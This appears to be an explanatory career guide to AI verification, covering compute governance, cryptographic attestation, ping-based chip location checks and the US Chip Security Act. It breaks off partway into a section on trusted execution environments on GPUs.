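# Careers in AI Verification and Hardware-Enabled Governance

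## What AI verification work is and the ideas it rests on

AI verification is the work of independently checking what a company or state claims about its development and use of AI. A company might claim that one of its data centres spent March answering customers' questions and trained no new model. A government might claim the same for every large data centre on its territory. An inspector could check such a claim by reading everything on the machines, but that would expose the weights of the company's models (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), its training methods and its customers' data. Few companies would allow a regulator that access, and a state would be very unlikely to allow it to a rival. Engineers therefore look for evidence that shows whether a claim is true while disclosing very little else.

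*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes two settings for such checks. In domestic oversight, a regulator checks companies under its own law and can penalise those it catches breaking it. In international oversight, a government or an international body checks another government, as when American inspectors checked Russian missiles under the START treaties. International checks are harder, and much of the design work is aimed at them, although governments have not yet made the agreements it would serve. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents its device as preparation for "potential international agreements". The case for preparing early is that a state has little reason to hold back, and risk falling behind, unless it can see that others are holding back too.

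### Why inspectors start from computing power

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power ("compute"). Sastry, Heim and colleagues give four reasons for inspecting compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It is detectable, because a large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips and draws a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a chip, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset or a trained model can make another. Its quantity is easy to measure. Finally, very few companies can make the chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues add in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules on them can leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

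Inspectors who tracked electricity or algorithms instead would have to be more intrusive to get the same assurance, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not gone through formal peer review. Electricity has too many other uses, and an algorithm takes up almost no physical space.

An agreement on this basis usually needs a compute threshold, a quantity above which a violation becomes possible. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) expresses the threshold either as a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) or as a processing speed (FLOP per second). Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" more loosely, as thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

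Verification misses anything smaller. Shavit concedes that someone can copy the weights of a forbidden model undetected and run them on consumer hardware. Chips and algorithms also get more efficient every year, and Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on compute is likely to hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor frontier AI development for a time, while others build defences.

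Counting chips also doesn't show what the chips are doing. Shavit writes that there is "no easily-observable difference" between training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse. The hardware is the same, and any difference is in the code and data. He compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges produce reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how they are configured and how long they run.

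A recent experiment narrows this claim. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the current in the wire it encircles. A monitor built on recordings of the declared work caught all 188 episodes in which forbidden training shared the chip's time with declared inference (running a trained model to produce outputs), with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. But if the operator secretly trains a model while making the reference recording, the monitor can miss hidden training later and raise no alarm. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One event is too few to estimate a rate from, but if that rate held, ten thousand monitored chips would produce over a thousand false alarms an hour.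 The 188 episodes were all training hidden among inference, so they do not settle Shavit's case of two training runs that differ only in what they teach the model.

### The vocabulary

Most of the field's terms come from cryptography and computer security. To illustrate them, suppose a lab tells an international inspectorate that one of its clusters ran only a chatbot in March. The lab is the *prover*, the party that makes the claim and tries to show that it is true. The inspectorate is the *verifier*, the party that checks the claim. In a treaty, the prover could be a government answering for the companies on its territory. A *workload* is a job that the chips run, such as serving the chatbot or training a model.

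The lab cannot hand over its records, so it makes a *hash commitment*. It feeds each hour's records through a function that turns any amount of data into a short string, and sends the inspectorate only the string. Nobody can practically work back from the string to the records, and any change to the records would change the string. If the inspectorate later asks about 3 p.m. on 14 March, the lab has to produce, in a secured facility, records that give the same string. A match shows that the lab has not altered the records since it sent the string, but not that they were true in the first place, so much of the design work concerns where and how a device captures the data.

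A *digital signature* ties a message to its sender. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a chip signs its hourly string, the inspectorate can confirm which chip sent it and that nobody changed it on the way. Engineers use the term *remote attestation* for a chip's signed statement about its own identity and software.

A signature can be trusted only if the key stays secret, which depends on the chip's maker. The *root of trust* is the part of a system that everything else relies on and nothing else checks. In an ordinary commercial chip, it might be a secret key that the manufacturer installed. Cankaya and colleagues base theirs on physics. A passive optical splitter gives the prover a copy of the light signal going to the verifier, so the prover can confirm that only the agreed strings leave the building. They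 avoid a shared chip because rival states may never agree on one that both believe is free of hidden changes.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A lab could use one to show that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the weights secret. These proofs require a lot of computation, and Shavit judged in 2023 that such methods could not yet scale to the largest training runs. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft from 2026, still proposes re-running sampled computations in a secured facility and switching to zero-knowledge proofs "if and when they become viable".

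### Which cheater the designs assume

How secure a mechanism has to be depends on who wants to defeat it. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, distinguishes three settings, and O'Gara and colleagues adopt the same classes:

- *Minimally adversarial*: attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. A cloud company under a domestic reporting rule might fit.
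- *Covertly adversarial*: attackers will spend substantial resources, but still want to avoid getting caught. A state that cheats on a treaty while hoping to stay in it is the standard case.
- *Openly adversarial*, or overt: attackers will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. An army that has already smuggled in its chips might be in this position.

Most treaty designs aim at the covert adversary. An overt cheater gives itself away, and Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That leaves the party that stays in the agreement and hides. Shavit defines his prover in just this way, and the idea goes back to the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. As the 2026 working draft puts their condition, cheating does not pay when the probability of detection $p$, multiplied by the cost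 $C$ of getting caught, exceeds the expected gain $G$:

$$p \cdot C > G$$

This makes the verifier's job much cheaper, because random samples can be enough. If a fraction $f$ of the prover's records is false and the verifier checks $k$ of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one false record is

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing the misreporting, however many records there are. Deterrence may take far fewer checks. If cheaters would lose ten times as much by being caught as they stand to gain, the chance of detection only has to exceed 10%, which takes 106 checks. The cheater's best response is to falsify a smaller share of records. If only 0.01% are false, the same 3,200 checks expose the misreporting only about 27% of the time. Sampling therefore suits rules on large-scale computing,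 where a violation has to be large to be useful.

The assumption also changes what the hardware must do. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply notice an attack on it, and tamper-proof if no relevant attacker can break it. Against a covert adversary, tamper-evident hardware and occasional visits may be enough. An overt adversary does not mind leaving traces, so the hardware has to withstand the attack or stop working. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to secure their hardware adequately.

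This reasoning has weaknesses, some of which the 2026 draft acknowledges. When a string fails to match, the cause could be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray flipping a bit, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Deterrence weakens if the prover can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but an agreement won't survive a verifier who treats every malfunction as cheating. The draft proposes testing for common false alarms beforehand and agreeing on steps of escalating disclosure. Attackers can also rehearse privately on a replica of the system, then use only the methods that worked there against the real one.

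### What there is to check

Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency to AI. The agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In the adapted scheme, every organisation with large clusters declares which clusters it owns and what it used them for, through technology that keeps the details confidential. A verifier must then establish four things, and five projects show how engineers have divided them up.

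| Goal, with the label in Baker and colleagues | A violation | Projects that bear on it most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chips ran the workload the prover declared (1A) | The prover declares inference, but the chips trained a model | Attestation on AI chips; cryptographic proof of training and inference; network taps |
| The declared workload complies with the rules (1B) | The prover openly declares training data with prohibited biological sequences in it | FlexHEG; attestation on AI chips |
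| The declared chips ran nothing else (2A) | A secret training run uses spare hours in a known data centre | Network taps; FlexHEG |
| No large cluster exists outside the declarations (2B) | A state builds a data centre that the verifier does not know about | Chip location verification |

The boundaries between these methods are looser than a table suggests. Location checks help track chips but don't show what they compute. Attestation covers the software on a chip, and the same protected hardware can run a verifier's tests on a model without revealing either side's secrets to the other. Cryptographic proofs show which computation produced a result, and they also help find hidden work if every trace on a chip has to match a declared run. FlexHEG, a proposed secure processor that would sit beside the AI chip, would check the rules on the spot and could block a forbidden job, so it would enforce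 rules as well as verify compliance. Cankaya and colleagues claim only goals 1A and 2A for their network taps. Evidence from the taps could be used in a later compliance check, but the proposal does not cover hidden data centres.

That omission matters because a rational cheater goes where detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues reason that a system's overall chance of catching a violation is roughly its chance of catching the kind it detects least well. A regime that would catch 99% of hidden workloads but only 30% of hidden data centres has about a 30% chance of catching a cheater. A commenter on the 2026 draft made this objection, saying that the proposal fails if a government and its companies can build sites the verifier never learns about. The draft's author agreed that the problem was very important and suspected that its solutions were more political than technical.

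Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to reach all four goals. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Judging by the paper's list of unsolved problems, an engineer in the field might design the taps and sensors, compare a scanned chip with its published design, write tests that catch faked training records, or build small clusters that both sides can physically guard. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to be open to circumvention until there is substantial progress on these problems.

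### Where the specialty came from, and its neighbours

The field is young. Hwang drew attention to the role of computing power in AI governance in 2018, but the proposals that shaped current verification work date from 2023 and 2024. Shavit proposed a scheme for monitoring large training runs in 2023. In January 2024, the CNAS report argued that chips already on sale had much of the necessary security hardware, though it was not yet hardened against an owner determined to break it. Kulp and colleagues at RAND published a study of hardware-enabled mechanisms the same year. The paper by O'Gara and colleagues came from discussions among hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers at an August 2024 workshop. Three long overviews then mapped the open problems: one by Scher and Thiergart in 2024, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) by Harack and colleagues, and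 one by Baker and colleagues. Baker's team could find only a handful of research papers from 2023 to 2025 explicitly on verifying frontier AI. By 2026, the network-tap design by Cankaya and colleagues had appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main academic venues in AI.

Verification differs from model evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might measure whether a model helps people build weapons, while someone in verification asks whether the model under test is the one the company actually runs, and whether the company has others. Baker and colleagues point out that a perfect set of tests would be little use to a verifier who could not run it confidentially or did not know that a hidden model existed. The two specialties overlap on the compliance goal, where evaluators supply the tests and verification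 engineers build the means to run them without leaks.

Export-control analysts instead start by asking which chips a country should sell, to whom, and with what effect. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes controls on AI chips as hard to target well. Verification can help because it concerns what happens to a chip after the sale. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring could spare more countries from such controls, though they think governments would need extremely high confidence before rolling back existing ones. Export officials can use location verification to check whether a chip has reached a forbidden buyer, and treaty inspectors can use the same signal to look for undeclared clusters.

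## Chip location verification and the Chip Security Act

Of the five projects, location verification has come closest to becoming law. In early December 2026, US congressional leaders agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. The act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported AI chips have ended up where they shouldn't be.

The bill is a response to smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner interviews Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, who says that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a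 user, and that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls using trade records, intelligence, tips and visits to buyers. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export.

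Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, disputes that smuggling is a large problem. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes its spokesperson, who calls smuggling a "nonfactor" and puts the diversion in recent court cases at under 0.5%. But court cases only include smuggling that investigators found, and Feldgoise points out that nobody knows how much they missed. If they missed half of all smuggling, the true total is twice what they found, and if they missed 90%, it is ten times what they found.

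### From a timed reply to a distance

Ping-based location verification rests on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Suppose an exporter has a licence to sell a chip to a data centre in Malaysia and wants to check that it is still there. The check works like this:

1. The exporter, or a company working for it, sets up a *landmark server* in Singapore. This is a trusted machine at a known place with an accurate clock. Renting one from a cloud provider is enough.
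2. The landmark sends the chip a *challenge*, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts timing. If the number were predictable, a smuggler could prepare the answer in advance and store it on a computer near the landmark.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built into it, and sends the result back.
4. The landmark stops timing and checks the signature, which identifies the chip that answered.
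5. The exporter converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

If $T$ is the round-trip time and $v$ the speed of the signal, the distance $d$ between the landmark and the chip satisfies

$$d \le \frac{vT}{2}.$$

Dividing by two accounts for the signal's trip out and back. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and about 300 km in a vacuum. A 12 ms reply therefore allows at most 6 ms each way, which puts the chip within 1,200 km if the signal went through fibre, or 1,800 km if it somehow travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum.

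Most internet traffic goes through fibre, so 1,200 km is the more realistic bound. But a determined smuggler could use a radio link, and radio waves in air travel almost as fast as light in a vacuum, so only the 1,800 km bound holds regardless of the smuggler's equipment. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan and farther from the mainland, so a 12 ms reply rules out both at either speed. A 14 ms reply rules out Hainan under the fibre bound of 1,400 km, but not under the vacuum bound of 2,100 km.

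The owner of a chip can easily slow a reply down, and so can congestion or indirect cable routes. These delays make $T$ larger and the circle wider, so the chip can appear farther away than it is. The owner can't make it appear nearer, because that would take a signal faster than light. A chip in Shenzhen can't produce a 5 ms reply to Singapore, whatever software its owner installs. Because delays only widen the circle, the exporter can send many challenges and keep only the fastest reply. If three replies take 12, 15 and 31 ms, the 12 ms reply gives the tightest bound.

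This protection depends on using each time as an upper bound on the chip's distance from a landmark. An owner who delays replies to some landmarks and not others then only makes some of the circles larger. Some software for locating internet users instead uses the delays to estimate a single point on the map, and selective delays can shift that estimate.

Signing takes time as well, and this affects accuracy. If the chip needs 2 ms to sign, only 10 of the 12 ms went on travel, and the fibre bound should be 1,000 km. An exporter who doesn't know the signing time has to keep the wider bound. Every unexplained millisecond adds 100 km in fibre or 150 km in a vacuum. The exporter can subtract a processing time $t_{\min}$:

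$$d \le \frac{v(T-t_{\min})}{2}.$$

But $t_{\min}$ has to be the shortest time in which anybody could produce the signature. If the exporter subtracts 2 ms and an attacker can sign in 0.5 ms, the calculated bound in fibre is 150 km too small. The error comes from the verifier's assumption about signing time, which is why chips that sign quickly, and always in about the same time, are easier to locate.

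A single landmark only places the chip within a circle, and a 1,200 km circle around Singapore also contains Jakarta. Suppose a landmark in Bangkok receives a reply in 15 ms. The chip must then be within 1,500 km of Bangkok if the signal travels at its speed in fibre, or 2,250 km at its speed in a vacuum, and Jakarta is outside both limits. Kuala Lumpur is inside the overlap of the Singapore and Bangkok circles, so the replies are consistent with the licence. Each additional landmark can shrink the overlap.

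The smallest area to which a chip can be traced depends on how close the landmarks are and how much delay remains unexplained. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from another news site. Twenty miles is 32 km, or about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time in fibre. At that resolution, an official could tell Malaysia from China but couldn't reliably tell one data centre from another nearby. This will often be enough for export controls, which mostly depend on the country a chip is in. A treaty inspector checking whether a chip is still in the building its owner declared would need another method.

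### The evidence that it works

Timing is one of several ways to locate a chip. *Chip Wall* (Shao 2026), a law review note, sorts them into methods in which the device reports its own position, such as GPS, methods that infer the position from the network the device is connected to, and methods that measure delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found delay measurement less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and judged it the most promising option. It estimated that a scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Because the paper was an introduction to the subject, that figure is best read as showing that the landmarks are cheap. It doesn't include the cost of investigating the results.

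A chip's network can be a poor guide to its physical location. In an October 2026 case, Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 Nvidia B300 chips, which US rules bar from export to China, on the network of state-owned China Telecom. Tom's Hardware reported that Lava couldn't say where the chips physically were.

Engineers have successfully demonstrated ping-based verification on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, in which Erich Grunewald of IAPS describes the method. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites the demonstration in support of the bill. The H100 was already in data centres in large numbers, and the method used the chip's existing ability to prove its identity, so at least some chips already abroad could take part without new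 hardware. But a cooperative demonstration is a much easier test than resisting a smuggler who has the chip in his own building and months to work on it. It also can't show how often the method would raise false alarms across thousands of sites with different networks, which an enforcement agency would have to know.

CSET's September 2026 comparison is the broadest. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed five categories: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and pings. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

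The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two that passed, modelling the cost of each and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections didn't detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. The ranking is therefore robust to the values the team varied, but the simulations didn't test the assumptions that all the scenarios share, or whether anyone can break a particular chip. They also compared only detections per dollar, and an inspector at the rack can see things that a ping doesn't reveal. The team recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

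### Nvidia's own tool

Nvidia sells the chips at issue and has said little about tracking them, but since December 2025 it has offered software that can do part of the tracking. The software, Fleet Intelligence, was at first a tool for customers to monitor the health and performance of their chips across several data centres. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The software supports the Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It provides remote attestation only on the two newer generations.

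Nvidia first required the tool in Southeast Asia. Cloud companies there must now enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings better access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which follows a Bloomberg report. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would also require the tool at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement covers some overseas providers and that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date, list of chip models or penalty for refusing.

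Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, but nobody outside the company has checked the number. Its spokesperson said "tens of millions" of GPUs were in service in approved countries. The tool would cover roughly 1% of those or less if both figures count the same kinds of chips, but the larger one could include GPUs that export rules don't restrict.

Fleet Intelligence also differs from the landmark scheme in who holds the evidence. Part of the method is the same, since Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has developed ways to estimate a chip's position from its operating data and from network delays. But the customer installs the program, and Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every user. An honest cloud company can use the program to show auditors where its chips are, but a company hiding chips can leave it off the servers it doesn't want anyone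 to see. CSET's finding that inventory tools fall short on security applies to Fleet Intelligence unless Nvidia adds trusted landmarks and timed, signed replies for every chip it sells abroad.

### What a location check misses

A chip can respond to a ping only if it is switched on and connected to the internet. Chips in a warehouse or under repair won't respond, nor will chips in a data centre that its owner has cut off from the internet for security. A smuggled chip on a closed network won't respond either, so a missing response is a reason to investigate but not proof of smuggling. If 1% of 100,000 tracked chips were off at any given moment, an official would have 1,000 unresponsive chips and no way to tell from the pings alone which ones had gone to China. Any workable rule has to specify how long a chip may be unresponsive before its owner must explain, and who then investigates.

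The method also proves where the key is, which is normally inside the chip. If somebody extracts the key, a computer near the landmark can answer in the chip's place while the chip works in another country. The speed-of-light calculation is still correct, but it applies to that computer instead of the chip. Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. How hard that is depends on the hardware that guards the key.

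GPU fingerprinting might help with stolen keys. Manufacturing leaves small physical differences between chips of the same model, and careful measurement can turn these into a fingerprint. A verifier would record the fingerprint before export and measure the chip again later. Someone with a copied key would then also have to imitate the original chip's physical behaviour. Tee and Happel (2026) report up to 100% success at recognising GPUs they had measured before.

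Their tests were small, so even a perfect score would be limited evidence. A method that makes no errors in 100 independent trials could still have a true error rate of about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The task also gets harder with scale. There are about five billion pairs among 100,000 chips, so a method that confuses one pair in a million would confuse about five thousand pairs. Fingerprints would also have to stay stable as chips age, heat up and receive new software. Even a perfect fingerprint would only identify the chip that is responding, and its location would still have to be inferred from the timing of the response.

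A location check does not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, and every chip there will pass its location check. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on a chip's location from checks on its user and on what the user does with it. The US government also treats them separately. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

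### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that version covered high-performance AI chips under export classifications 3A090 and 4A090 and required them to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

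Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Republican, sponsored the measure in the House. Before the bill's introduction, Foster told Reuters that he also planned to have regulators stop unlicensed chips from starting up (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a passage saying that the bill may not be construed as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing means limiting what a chip will do inside or outside set boundaries. The act would therefore help officials find a diverted chip but wouldn't let them turn it off. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, Foster has said he will propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a licence to run and to verify it before going online.

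By February 2026 the bill had 9 sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House. In March the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main clauses. Within one year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require covered chips sent abroad to have a mechanism that reliably verifies whether they have been illegally diverted. The requirement would also apply to chips that a buyer re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Verification would have to be reliable only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the techniques would have to be feasible on the day the act becomes law.

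Under the committee's text, a chip security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits at the buyer's site qualify, so pings aren't required. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, attestations (a company's own declarations) and ping-based signals. Commerce would choose among them, so much of the act's effect depends on a rule that officials have yet to write. If they accept company declarations or inventory software, exporters could comply with methods that CSET considers insecure. CSET advises accepting any method that meets its four criteria, which for now would leave inspections and pings.

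In 2026 supporters tried to pass the measure as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. This route is fast but uncertain. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to strip a different chip bill, the Gain AI Act, from the defence package. In November 2026, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports. The version the House had passed lacked comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff. The Trump administration was discussing the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

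Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia, and returned eleven days later. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States over suspected chip smuggling. The company says it complies with export law, and Huang says there is no evidence of diversion. Foster told reporters that the controversy had increased support for the bill among his colleagues.

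On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills in the package. People familiar with the talks told the journalist Maggie Eastland that he was the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed and that the bills had changed minimally. As of 4 December the Chip Security Act was not law. Congressional leaders had not released the final text of the package, which both chambers still had to pass and the president still had to sign. If the one-year deadline in the March text survives and the president signs in December, Commerce would have to impose the requirement by December 2027.

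### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group of US chip companies, including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had discussed the technical questions with him and that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

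Foster is a sponsor of the bill and the only source for the conversation, so his word alone doesn't prove much. But he is better placed than most politicians to understand what engineers tell him, because he worked as a particle physicist and designed several chips. The independent experts Reuters interviewed in 2025 also agreed that the technology was available. Nvidia has since required its customers to use location software, so it can hardly maintain that locating chips is infeasible.

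The two sides may partly mean different things by the word. It is feasible to measure delays and report a chip's probable country, and Nvidia told Reuters in December 2025 that its software could do that. It is harder to know whether a system can withstand smugglers who stand to make millions of dollars by defeating it, and "untested" is a fair description of that resistance. CSET's analysis treats pings as secure enough to qualify, while acknowledging serious limitations. The association's objection is a better argument for testing the method against real attacks before relying on it than for requiring no check at all, particularly since the bill would accept a physical inspection.

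Some critics think the information would be of little use even if it were accurate. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a location means little without context: a chip in Singapore could be serving a US company's regional customers or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The point about context is correct, and it is why the rules on remote access exist. But it doesn't apply when a chip licensed for Singapore responds from somewhere else or stops responding. Feldgoise expects location verification only to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, and says it's unknowable how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

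Security critics worry that the verification mechanism itself might let intruders in. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the security case in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2: Building an Attack Surface* (2026). An attack surface is the set of places where an intruder can try to get into a system. Dalton also objects that attaching the act to the defence bill is inhibiting debate about it.

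The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, replies that the text rules out any requirement for a kill switch. It also argues that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are, and that operators of offline data centres could choose audits. This answers the charge about kill switches well, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about attack surfaces, because even software that only reports information can leak it. Lava found the chips at China Telecom through Nvidia's own monitoring tool, which data-centre operators install for internal use but outsiders can often reach over the internet, sometimes without a password. There the leak helped to expose possible smuggling, but the same weakness in compulsory location software could show a hostile government where an American ally keeps its AI chips. A design that sends only a signed random number reveals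 much less than one that uploads operating data, so the choice of mechanism affects privacy as well as security.

Rehman, who says she has no legal background, makes the opposite complaint, that the bill is too weak. It allows "periodic" inspections, and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason. She also thinks a year is too long to wait, and notes that the May 2025 version had shorter deadlines. Commerce could meet both objections without a change in the law by requiring unannounced visits and acting before the deadline.

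### Who did the work, and the jobs a mandate would create

Much of the public work on chip location came from policy researchers at small think tanks. Brass, Aarne and Grunewald wrote or spoke about it while at IAPS, as did Burga at the Institute for Progress. At CSET, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen combined a security assessment with a large cost simulation. Such work requires knowledge of export law and skill in statistics and programming, but not the ability to design a chip. The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's software required engineers, and Tee and Happel's fingerprinting depends on measuring hardware carefully. The idea behind location verification is older than its use on AI chips, and companies already earn money from it.

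GeoComply is one such company, and its sales page, *Location verification for export controls*, offers location checks to exporters' compliance teams. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicts that location verification would be the main way of complying with the act. GeoComply would profit if that came true. A vendor in this market would need network engineers to place and calibrate landmarks, security engineers to protect them, and analysts to distinguish smuggling from ordinary outages. Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has also requested a location prototype.

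Nvidia has begun hiring before any mandate. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) lists three new senior posts, all reporting to Huang: a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice president for global intelligence and national security. As of 30 November 2026, the company was still considering outside candidates for the compliance post. The new vice president will lead a team that assesses the national security risk of products, services and customers. These jobs suit people with experience in export law, intelligence or corporate security. More technical work would come from extending attestation to more chips, making signing times short and predictable, and checking customers' sites after delivery.

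Firms between Nvidia and the user would also have work to do. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) gives the example of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has set up a hub in Malaysia. Resellers like this would have to track which chips went to which buyer, and cloud companies would have to install the software and answer auditors' questions about chips that had stopped reporting.

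The March text would give Commerce Department officials a year to decide which mechanisms qualify, in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. They would need people who can judge whether vendors' claims about accuracy and security are true. Once the rule took effect, BIS would have to audit exporters' evidence, decide which flagged chips to pursue, and send someone to look for them. The number of new posts would depend on the bureau's budget, because requiring a rule doesn't in itself fund the staff to enforce it.

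## Trusted execution and remote attestation on AI chips

Remote attestation can help show whether a chip is being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions, because it covers software as well as the chip's identity. A location check can show that the chip is in Malaysia, for example, but not what it is being used for. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs support remote attestation.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's owner and can attest to what it runs. Nvidia added this feature for cloud customers. A hospital that rents a server, for example, may not want the cloud company to read its patients' records. Ordinary encryption protects the records in storage and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt data before it can work on it. A TEE protects the records while the processor works on them.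 Vendors call the service *confidential computing*.

A GPU can't provide all of this on its own. Nvidia's version depends on an Intel or AMD processor (CPU) in the same server (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). The CPU runs a *confidential virtual machine*, a computer simulated in software, and encrypts that machine's memory with a key the server's owner can't read. The customer's program starts inside the virtual machine and sends work to the GPU in encrypted form.

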